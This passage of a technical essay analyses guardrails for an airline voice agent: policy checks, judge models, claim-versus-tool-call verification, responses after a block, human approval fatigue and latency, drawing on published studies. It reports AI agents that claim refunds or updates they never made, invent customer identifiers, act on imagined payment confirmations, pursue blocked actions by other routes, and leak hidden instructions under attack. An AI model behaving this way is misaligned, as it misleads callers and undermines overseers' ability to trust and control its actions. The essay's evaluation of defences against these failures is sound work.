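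The ledger now has two entries, the fare and the seat fee. The harness samples three drafts. Two contain only `issue_refund(4471, $180)`, and one also refunds the $15 seat fee, so the vote keeps only the fare refund. But the accompanying reply is "I've refunded your fare and your seat fee."

The counter allows the refund because it brings the total to $180, below the $200 limit, and the judge finds no medical advice. The test of claims finds two claimed refunds but only one call, so it sends the draft back. The model adds `issue_refund(4471, $15)`, which raises the total to $195. Every claim now has a matching call, so the in-car harness would release the reply and the calls together.

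If the payment system then accepts the $180 but rejects the $15, the caller has already heard a false claim. The airline should hold the reply, run the refund calls, and compare the reply with the results. In the meantime, the agent can say "One moment while I put that through", which doesn't claim anything has happened. Once the error comes back, the model can write "I've refunded your $180 fare, but the $15 refund for the seat didn't go through."

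The ledger also helps check vague replies. If the model writes "You're all set", a judge has to recognise this as a claim of success. Code can then treat it as a claim about every request in the ledger and reject it because the seat fee is still outstanding.

### Misheard names and numbers

A correct rule can give a wrong verdict if it receives a wrong fact. If a caller gives her customer number as 4471 and the agent hears 4417, the counter looks up the total for 4417, finds it below $200 and allows a refund to a stranger. The agent's claim that it made a refund also matches a successful tool call.

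Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested how well voice agents handle customer-service tasks that text agents had already attempted. There were 278 tasks, including 50 for an airline. They tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, first with clear American voices and then with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed:

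| Agent | All tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 85 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 54 | 53 |
| Voice agents, clear audio | 31–51 | 28–48 |
| Voice agents, realistic audio | 26–38 | 30–40 |

With clear audio, the best voice agent almost matched GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, so much of the gap between voice agents and GPT-5 is probably due to differences in reasoning rather than misheard speech. The best agents did clearly worse with realistic audio.

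The researchers examined 91 failed runs. Of these, 43 came from tasks that text agents completed but most voice agents failed even with clear audio, and 48 from tasks that most voice agents completed with clear audio but not with realistic audio. They attributed 29 failures to the agent's faulty reasoning, 26 to transcription errors, 12 to things the agent made up, and 14 to the simulated caller. The rest were mostly agents that stopped responding or ran out of time. Identity checks were the main bottleneck because agents got names and email addresses wrong, even when callers spelled them out, and couldn't continue without a match. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool.

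For R1, a misheard name usually causes a false block, and some callers would get far more false blocks than others. On retail tasks, adding varied accents reduced the xAI agent's completion rate from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The voices were synthetic, so real callers may fare differently. An airline should still measure false blocks separately for callers with different accents, because a good average could hide a serious problem for some of them.

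### Invented and outdated facts

The agent can also supply a wrong fact even when it hears everything correctly. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, distinguishes invented parameters, such as a made-up name or ID, from claims about actions that never happened. To guard against invented identifiers, the in-car harness blocks any that do not appear in an earlier tool result.

The airline would need an exception to this rule because callers read out their own booking numbers. `verify_caller` could accept a spoken number, while `issue_refund` would accept only the customer number from the verified booking, which would also stop the refund to customer 4417. But the check can confirm only that an identifier came from a tool result. If a booking covers a family of four, the result contains all four passenger numbers, and the agent may still pick the wrong one.

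An invented fact can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button while booking a trip and claimed to see a payment confirmation that was not in the tool output. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. If it had said "I've added the trip to your calendar", the sentence would have matched successful calls. A check would also have had to trace the reservation details to a tool result to catch the error.

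Facts can also go out of date during a call. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer voice models on tasks in which records can change without notice, so an agent finds out only by checking them again. The best model completed 49% of the tasks on a single attempt, although the tasks were hard in many other ways too.

The in-car engine tracks the agent's own actions after a reading and marks a value as unknown if it can't predict their effect. It can't account for changes that someone else makes. If a flight is listed as cancelled when a call begins and the airline reinstates it two minutes later, a check that relies on the first lookup would approve a refund that the airline no longer owes.

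The harness should therefore fetch the booking again immediately before the refund. Because the booking could still change between the fetch and the refund, the booking system can give each record a version number that changes with every edit. The refund request includes the version number that the check used, and the payment step rejects the request if the current number is different. Speech has no equivalent safeguard, because "Your flight is cancelled" can become false while the agent is saying it. The airline can only look up such facts as late as possible.

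### Checking the system of record

Polaris, Hippocratic AI's system for calls with patients, makes this kind of lookup part of the conversation. In the original version (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024, *Polaris*), one model talked to the patient and several specialist models supervised it. One specialist worked out which drug a patient meant, since patients often mispronounce drug names or mix up similar ones. The system could also bring in a human supervisor.

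*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with more than thirty supervising models. One verifier checks the agent's claims about appointments against the scheduling system. The agent told patients about nonexistent appointments in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions without the verifier and 0.13% with it. Slower models found the remaining cases within minutes of the call, and staff could ring the patient back. All of these figures come from the company.

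The company says only that it audited "thousands" of interactions. If 5,000 of them used the verifier, 0.13% would be six or seven cases, so the true rate is uncertain. Parikh writes that the verifier catches errors before the patient hears them, whereas the paper describes the agent correcting itself during the call. If the correction comes after the false statement, the verifier works more like a background observer than a pre-action check.

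For the airline, the equivalent is to check the payment system for a refund before the agent claims there is one. This would catch an invented refund and a failed one. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had misheard the amount, because the payment system would still show a refund for the wrong amount.

### Reading back and confirming

Only the caller can tell the agent that it misheard her, so when Polaris fills in forms, it reads important details such as names, phone numbers and dates back to the patient and saves only the values she confirms. Human reviewers checked a sample of calls and corrected at least one field in about 0.5% of them. In 60% of the calls with errors, the cause was speech recognition or another part of the software, not the model that extracts the answers.

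The confirmation itself can be misheard, because a speech recogniser can easily mistake "no" for "now". When Polaris's recogniser returns a single word, a second model compares it with similar-sounding words and picks the one that best fits the conversation. According to the company, this cut errors on such replies from 2.4% to 0.2% and added 100 milliseconds of delay.

Polaris also gives its recogniser details from the patient's record. In the company's example, the recogniser transcribes a patient's street as "Gear Boulevard" without the stored address, and correctly as "Geary Blvd" with it. This is risky while the agent is still checking the caller's identity. If an impostor gives a surname that is nearly right, the recogniser may transcribe it as the one on file, and `verify_caller` would then compare the record with itself. The airline should not give the recogniser the booking's details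 until the caller is verified.

The agent has to be just as careful about what it reads back. It can repeat "M-A-I-E-R" to a caller who has just spelled it, but asking "Did you mean Meyer?" would give an impostor the right answer.

A "yes" should also apply to one exact action. Matveev's harness stores the complete tool call while it waits for confirmation, and runs that same call if the user agrees. If the airline's model had to write the tool call again after the caller agreed to $180, it might write $810 or choose another card. The counter would stop $810, but R2 doesn't restrict which card gets the money. The harness should still recheck the stored tool call before running it, in case the day's total or the booking changed while the caller was deciding.

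Reading everything back would make calls tedious. Polaris asks a specific question when the recogniser is unsure or a value is implausible, instead of asking the patient to repeat everything. The airline could do the same for most details and still read back every refund amount, since $15 and $50 are equally plausible.

Reading a caller's claim back to her doesn't help if she is mistaken or lying. If she wrongly says that the airline cancelled her flight, she will confirm it when asked, so the harness has to check the booking.

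## What happens after a block

When a check blocks a reply or a tool call, the caller is still on the line and needs an answer. The airline has to decide in advance what happens next, and a bad choice can lose much of the benefit of a good check.

### Five responses and what the caller hears

A caller asks whether she can fly ten days after an operation. The agent's model drafts "Most people are fine by then", and the judge blocks it under R4.

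The simplest response is to refuse. The agent says it can't answer, and the caller can ask about something else. The harness can also replace the draft with a prepared sentence, such as "Your doctor can tell you whether it's safe to fly", which gives her some help with hardly any delay. The harness then has to record the sentence she heard, or the model will continue as if it had given the blocked advice.

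Another option is to send the draft back to the model with the reason it was blocked. The caller waits while the model writes a new reply, which might be "I can't advise you on that, but I can look for a later flight." If that reply passes, she never learns there was a problem. Passing the call to an employee may get her a better answer, though she may have to wait on hold and explain everything again. If the platform ends the call, she gets no answer and no explanation.

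By default, ElevenLabs ends the call when a reply breaks a company's custom rule. If the company holds each reply until it passes the check, it can choose to have the model try again instead. ElevenLabs then removes the blocked reply from the conversation, gives the model an instruction, and checks the new reply too. If three attempts fail, the call ends.

The retry instruction determines what the caller hears next. By default, the agent is told to apologise, say it can't answer, and ask whether she would like to know something else, so she gets a refusal rather than a second attempt at her question. A company can instead quote the blocked reply and ask for a compliant one, or tell the model to transfer the call to another agent or a person. But the model has just broken a rule, so it may not follow the transfer instruction either. An airline that wants to be sure of the transfer should have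 the harness make it.

Retries work badly after a false block. Suppose a passenger asks where the airport's medical centre is, and the judge misclassifies the agent's directions as medical advice. Any correct answer will resemble the first, so the judge may well block all three attempts, and the platform will end the call.

The reason sent back to the model must also be worded carefully, because the model may repeat it aloud. For R1, "verification failed" is safer than "the surname doesn't match", which would help an impostor.

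### The agent's next proposal

Error rates measured on a fixed list of items leave out what the agent does after a block. It may give up, find a compliant way to finish, or try the same forbidden action in another form. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, describes a person who refused several of an agent's requests for permission. The agent carried on with a different approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

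A closed-loop test includes these reactions because the agent goes on after each block. Ray ran one on AgentDojo's planted attacks, with a small agent (7 billion parameters). The harness dropped every tool call that a judge scored at or above a threshold. Each condition had 949 runs:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
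| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls of any kind. The drawback is clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded in 560 runs even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate interfered much less, but its overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

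A judge can score well on a fixed list of test items and still be of little use as a gate. Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge demonstrably beat on Ray's 132 static items, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds he tried. At the strictest threshold, it blocked 35% of calls in the banking tasks but lowered the number of successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

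Ray then repeated 389 of the runs in each condition and compared them pair by pair. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. His explanation is that blocking one call changes what the agent does later, which can lead it into a different attack.

This is plausible, but some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Without a gate, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Running the agent twice without a gate and counting the attacks that succeeded in only one run would show how much variation to expect.

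Ray also uses a small mathematical model to show why a judge's past scores matter. The agent makes a proposal and, if the check blocks it, makes one more. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal scored high and only 2% of the time if it scored low.

Suppose the check must limit violations to 5% of runs. It then blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run if it stores the first score, 0.86 if it uses only the current score and the attempt number, and 1.14 if it uses one fixed threshold.

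The airline's counter for R2 can leave out blocked refunds, but its judge for R4 should take blocked replies into account. "You'd be comfortable in an aisle seat by then" sounds harmless on its own, but right after a blocked answer about surgery, it may be the same advice in different words.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

In their review, Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They attribute this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, but caution that the result comes from a single study and needs replication.

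That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It tested each model without a check, with a judge that applied general criteria, and with a judge that also had the policy's safety rules. The same model served as both agent and judge. After a rejection, the agent received a criticism and could revise its proposal, with up to three attempts per turn. If the judge rejected all three, the harness let the last one through.

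The table compares agents without a check to agents whose judge had the rules, in percent of tasks:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed, with check | Completed safely, no check | Completed safely, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

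The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a check, so the check can't be the reason safe completion stayed below 5%. If anything, it raised the rate slightly.

Many of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail run without a check, when a customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted it, and the benchmark counted the task as completed. Agents did this without being blocked first, so the evidence does not fully support the review's explanation.

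The 94% is also hard to interpret. It is the share of non-compliant proposals that the judge intercepted when GPT-OSS-20B did the retail tasks. But an audit of the same model's retail runs found invented identifiers in 93.7% of them, and Sah and colleagues appear to count only three rejections on safety grounds in the retail tasks. The 94% most likely covers a narrower set of violations than the audit.

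Sah and colleagues also report that agents rarely completed a task after a rejection, but these agents rarely completed tasks without one either. Across the runs with a judge, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they had neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% when they had only rejections, and 7.7% when they had both.

The judge's rejections worked as intended in some runs. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a passenger's flights before verifying her identity. The judge rejected the call and named the missing step. The agent then apologised, asked for her details and completed the change safely.

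Of the 2,414 series of rejections, more than 95% ended after one rejection. In 28 runs, the judge rejected three proposals in a row, each time for the same reason, and the agent completed the task in only one of those runs. A higher retry limit would therefore have achieved very little. What the harness does at the limit matters more. Letting the last proposal through may be acceptable in an experiment, but on the airline's phone line it would mean paying a refund that the check had just rejected three times.

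### Checks that helped agents finish

Blocking can also raise the number of tasks an agent completes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks in code to the airline tasks of τ²-bench. One looks up a reservation and tests whether the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken permit a cancellation. If a check rejects a call, the agent receives a structured reason and can make another plan.

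The small model gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 42.0% of its attempts with the checks and 29.6% without them. A larger repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain (43.1% versus 30.8%). The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

The gain arises because the benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids, and the score depends on the final state of the database. When the agent ran without checks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong although no tool had reported an error. A check that stops a forbidden cancellation keeps the database correct and signals to the agent that something is wrong.

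On some tasks, the agent only has to refuse the request. In one, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most one of 16 without them.

The checks didn't help in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden requests. They also couldn't make the agent find a better plan. In one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same check, and all five attempts failed.

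The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while the baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks. They also didn't compare a detailed reason with a bare refusal, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

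Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested corrective feedback on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Before each tool call, a model checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a required call, and whether the proposed call is unnecessary. If any check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two retries. If the retries also fail, the harness permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

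Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the scenarios and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed and failed two it had passed. Adding safety instructions to its prompt raised its score by just 0.4 points.

Opus's most common mistake was to leave out a call that the task required, so feedback could help by telling it what to do next, which is easier than getting an agent to give up something forbidden. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, so part of the checks' effect may have been to steer agents towards answers that this grader prefers.

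*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to proceed after a block. The agent first writes a plan as a set of steps and branches. A program verifier then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the formal rules. If the proof fails, the agent repairs the plan and tries again. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call, because the agent may depart from the plan or the proof may be incomplete.

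Suppose the agent tries to cancel a reservation before checking whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. The monitor blocks the call, and the agent gets back the remaining steps of its plan. These include the missing check and what to do for each result, so the agent doesn't have to work out its next step from an error message.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, and its agents never broke the written rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria's success rate on τ²-bench's airline tasks was 88%, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

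The results suggest that agents with a plan can recover from blocks. With planning but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks but only 38% of all the tasks without a violation. Adding the monitor raised the share completed without a violation to 62%, while total completion stayed the same. He and colleagues never ran the same monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how much the plan contributed to recovery.

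In the retail tasks, Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from 53.5% to 90.4% with Soteria. Preventing violations could account for only a small part of that gain, because the model broke a rule in only about 12% of those tasks without any check. Most of the gain must therefore come from planning.

Enforcement sometimes reduced task completion too. On 43 long tasks from Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% with no check, counting tasks where it broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria's perfect record on rules calls for the same caution as Agent-C's, because it covers only the rules as written. The researchers corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

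The studies used different agents, benchmarks and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Some of the contrast comes from differences in the tasks. In AgentDojo, the user's task is always legitimate, so blocking a call it needs can only hinder it. In some of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the agent is supposed to refuse, so a block can help it reach the right outcome.

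The checks also differed in accuracy and in what they told the agent. Ray's strict gate dropped most calls, while the cancellation check in *Reason Less, Verify More* blocked only forbidden ones and gave a reason. Sah and colleagues used weak agents that judged their own proposals. They counted a task as unsafe if the agent invented an identifier at any point. Reddy and colleagues scored only the final database, so some of their successes might have failed Sah and colleagues' stricter test.

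For the airline, a block should therefore come with a next step whenever code can work one out. If a caller has already received $150 today and the model proposes a $100 refund, the check can return two permitted options for the model to offer, a refund of up to $50 (the amount left under R2) or a transfer to staff.

### Handing the decision to a person

An employee can take over the whole call, or stay in the background and approve a single action. Either way, the airline relies on that person to notice what the software missed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems weakens the skills oversight requires.

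Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after its judge blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users may not look closely at what they approve. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts, though this doesn't prove carelessness because most of the commands are probably routine. An experiment by the company gives stronger evidence. According to a summary by Hyrax, testers stopped 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the judge stopped 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

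Anthropic was testing its own product, and the judge did far worse in the outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, so the comparison between people and software may come out differently in other settings. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing people with people.

Reviews of AI-written code show a similar trend over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell during the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

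Approval by habit is partly a design problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

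*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that it contains raw rows.

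Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four prompts:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's rule and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

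The last prompt shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then decides whether that breaks the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Each reviewer made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one unsafe request in a hundred may well become less attentive.

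Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the software behind that prompt block actions without human review. One agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed four fewer legitimate tasks. They suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people the cases with missing evidence, along with a statement of what is missing.

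The airline should likewise send only some blocked actions to an employee. At the error rates in the opening section's example, about two in three blocks are mistakes. If an employee reviewed every block, most of the requests would be harmless, and approving them would soon become routine. Code should therefore refuse a refund over the cap without asking anyone, and an employee should handle cases such as a caller whose flight record is incomplete.

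The employee's screen should also show the circumstances of the request, such as "The caller failed verification twice before passing, then asked to move this refund to a new card," rather than just "Refund $180 to customer 4471?" It should show whether the airline could get the money back, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts in general.

The airline can measure whether its employees are still paying attention by mixing in a few test requests that they should reject. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

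## How much time a check takes

A caller hears silence while a check runs, so the airline can use only checks that finish before she loses patience.

### How long people wait for a reply

People answer each other very quickly. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation*, timed replies in ten languages. The average gap after a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Human turn-taking development* reports an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, from the larger collection of languages that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) used in *From text to talk*. Speakers need over 600 milliseconds to prepare something to say, so Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and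 its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people start preparing an answer before the other person has finished.

A longer pause before an answer can suggest that the answer will be "no". *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* describes an experiment that recorded listeners' brain responses to "yes" and "no" after requests and offers. When the answer came after 300 milliseconds, "no" produced the response typical of an unexpected word. When it came after a full second, the responses to "yes" and "no" no longer differed, so the listeners had stopped expecting a "yes". A caller who asks for a refund and hears nothing for a second may also come to expect a refusal.

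The airline's caller may also start talking again. *Whose turn is it anyway?* found that people on video calls who got no answer usually repeated the question, rephrased it or prompted the other person. If she does this, a reply that has just passed the check may no longer fit what she has said, and the harness has to start over.

People allow machines more time to respond than they allow each other. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) puts the preferred response time for virtual agents at around one second. Products can be slower. *TASTE2* (2026) timed ChatGPT's voice mode in March 2026 and measured an average of 1.37 seconds, with 1.06 seconds after short inputs and 2.24 seconds after a minute of speech.

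### Where one second goes

Mukherjee and colleagues also aim for about a second in Polaris, the system that phones patients. Their figures for a typical turn are:

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the caller has finished, and transcribing her words | 150–300 |
| Waiting for the language model's first token | about 500 |
| Producing the first sound | 100–200 |
| Total | 750–1,000 |

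That leaves at most 250 milliseconds for a check, and nothing at all if the other stages are slow.

Stages can overlap, however. For *Voice-Light*, Braun (2026) built a cascaded voice agent and traced 13 turns in detail. The medians were 502 milliseconds to decide that the speaker had finished, 336 for the model's first word, 444 for the first audio and 95 to deliver it. These total 1,377 milliseconds, but playback began after a median of 836 because the agent started writing before it was sure the speaker had finished. Across all 36 measured turns, the first audio left the server after a median of 758 milliseconds, although the slowest turn took 1,652. Braun tested with a single speaker, so the results don't show how the agent would perform with other voices or connections.

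A speech-to-speech model can save much of this time. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), one produced its first token within 40 milliseconds for 90% of queries, while a speech recogniser followed by a text model of similar size needed about 800 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time taken to decide that the speaker has finished. The airline could use the time saved to run a check, but it would still need a way to hold back the audio.

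A refund takes longer than an ordinary reply even without a check. The model runs once to choose the tool and again to write the reply, with the tool call in between (*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, 2026). In Braun's sessions, a web search took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in several cases and about two seconds in others.

### From microseconds to seconds

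Code that only evaluates rules takes almost no time. Tallam timed the core of the five-plane policy engine with 32 rules. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. For AgentSpec, Dantas and colleagues cite milliseconds per rule. *AnovaX* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that runs on a personal computer, reports that it takes under 50 milliseconds in total to check an action for safety and dispatch it, while the model takes 0.7 to 2.0 seconds to plan.

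Fetching the facts for a rule usually takes much longer than evaluating it. Tallam's test simulated the network and the company's other controls, so its microsecond timings leave out the time needed to reach a gateway. A round trip within one data centre usually takes a millisecond or less, but one between continents can take more than 100 milliseconds. R2 also needs the day's total from the payment system. Kang and colleagues estimate that ToolGuard, the code-based check in the tests of PolicyGuard, made seven to ten lookups of its own in each task that required a change.

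The time a judge takes depends mostly on how much it writes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, compared small judges that read an agent's whole record just before its final reply. They describe their own judge's delay as "sub-second", but that is the time to its first token. AgentDoG writes an analysis of several hundred tokens along with its verdict, whereas Llama Guard writes three or four tokens. Multiplying the average number of tokens by the time per token, and adding the wait for the first one, gives the approximate time for a complete answer:

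| Judge | Parameters | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.08–0.14 s |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 0.2–0.3 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 0.8 billion | 5–6 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 4 billion | 8–11 s |

The smallest model is therefore dozens of times slower than the largest. The analysis sometimes makes the check more effective. In 260 attempts to make an agent leak hidden instructions and similar information, 109 leaks reached the user without a check, and the same number did with either of the fast judges. The two versions of AgentDoG cut this to 76 and 70. But in 35 cases from another benchmark, Llama Guard took a tenth of a second and cut the harmful replies from 33 to 14, about the same as the larger AgentDoG's 15.

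### PolicyGuard's delays

General-purpose models that read a whole conversation and a policy also take seconds to reach a verdict. Kang and colleagues timed PolicyGuard on the simulated airline's 50 tasks, with four attempts at each:

| Agent and judge | Median delay, passed checks | Average task, no check | Average task, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 for both | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
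| GPT 5.4 with GPT 5.4-mini as judge | 2.6 s | 32.4 s | 32.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for both | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

The median delays cover only passed checks, because Kang and colleagues measured from the proposed call to the tool's result, and a blocked call has no result. They leave out 37% of the checks with Sonnet as judge, 44% with GPT 5.4 and 58% with Gemini. They also leave out the time after a block, when the agent reads the reason, perhaps asks the customer a question, and proposes a new call that needs its own check.

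Suppose ten callers ask for refunds and every check takes 8 seconds. Six refunds pass the first check. The other four fail, the model spends 2 seconds correcting each one, and the corrected versions pass a second check. The median time for a passed check is 8 seconds, but those four callers each waited 18 seconds, and the average wait for all ten was 12 seconds.

The task times include blocks and what follows them, so they are a better guide to the total delay. They still understate the delay a customer who wants a change would notice, because the average includes tasks where the agent refuses and may never propose a call for the judge to check. But the researchers waited for each complete answer and didn't reuse the judge's processing of the unchanging policy text, so a tuned system could be faster.

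With the mini model as judge, the average task took only 0.4 seconds longer than with no check. The difference is probably this small partly by luck. Each task had about one check, which took 2.6 seconds, so the added time should have been closer to 3 seconds, and the rest of the conversation must have run a little faster in that test. The smaller judge also made more mistakes. The agent completed 26 of the 50 tasks correctly in all four attempts, compared with 29 with the full-size judge and 23 with no check.

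Measurements like these are rare. In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues reported that none of the 38 studies they reviewed measured how much a check lengthened a whole task. They found no overhead figure of any kind for five of the six enforcement systems they compared. Their main search ended in May and didn't include PolicyGuard.

### Ways to cut or hide the delay

If the airline runs independent checks at the same time, the caller waits only for the slowest. This can waste work, since the airline pays for the judge's verdict even when the counter for R2 would have blocked the turn anyway. The airline can also check each sentence while the model writes the next, as SentGuard does.

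Running cheap checks first saves that money, and it also saves time if the expensive judge reads only what a cheap one flags. If a fast judge takes 0.15 seconds and sends one item in ten to a judge that takes 8 seconds, the average delay is 0.15 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.95 seconds. Nine callers in ten wait only 0.15 seconds, while the tenth waits 8.15 seconds. As in Claude Code, violations that the fast judge fails to flag never reach the better one.

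Some work can be done before the call. PolicyGuard's checklists and the in-car assistant's compiled rules both mean that a model doesn't have to interpret the policy every time. But a mistake in the compiled version affects every call until someone finds it, and the airline has to recompile whenever the policy changes. It should recompile before the new version goes live. The in-car assistant compiles on the first turn of a conversation, and if the airline did the same, one caller would have to wait.

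The agent can also prepare its answer early, as people do. Braun's agent can begin a private draft after about 160 milliseconds of silence, before it knows whether the speaker has finished. It discards the draft if the final transcript contains different words. On the nine turns where it could use the draft, audio left the server after a median of 667 milliseconds, compared with 1,513 milliseconds on the four where it couldn't. The early start may not explain the whole difference, because the turns with usable drafts may have been easier.

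A check can run on such a draft while it is still private, so that the verdict is ready when the caller stops talking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* describes an agent that also runs the tool while speech recognition is still under way. Running a tool early is fine for finding flight times but dangerous for `issue_refund`, because the caller may say, "Refund my fare... no, actually, move me to Friday." The harness should run only harmless lookups early, and R1 still applies to those that fetch a booking.

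The simplest way to save time is to check fewer things. PolicyGuard skips every call that only reads data, and AgentDoG runs once, before the final reply, because the delays would add up if it ran after every tool call. But PolicyGuard doesn't check spoken promises, and AgentDoG can't stop a payment that an earlier tool call has already made. The airline can't skip the check on `lookup_booking`, because that call only reads data but can show the model a stranger's travel plans. That check takes almost no time, since it only has to find an earlier "match" in the trace.

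The agent can fill any remaining delay with speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), spoken fillers improved people's ratings of the response time at delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds. They didn't significantly improve how competent the agent seemed or whether people wanted to talk to it again. Loading icons and sounds didn't significantly improve even the ratings of response time. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* cites one experiment in which users preferred fillers to silence and another in which fillers made voice agents seem less intelligent.

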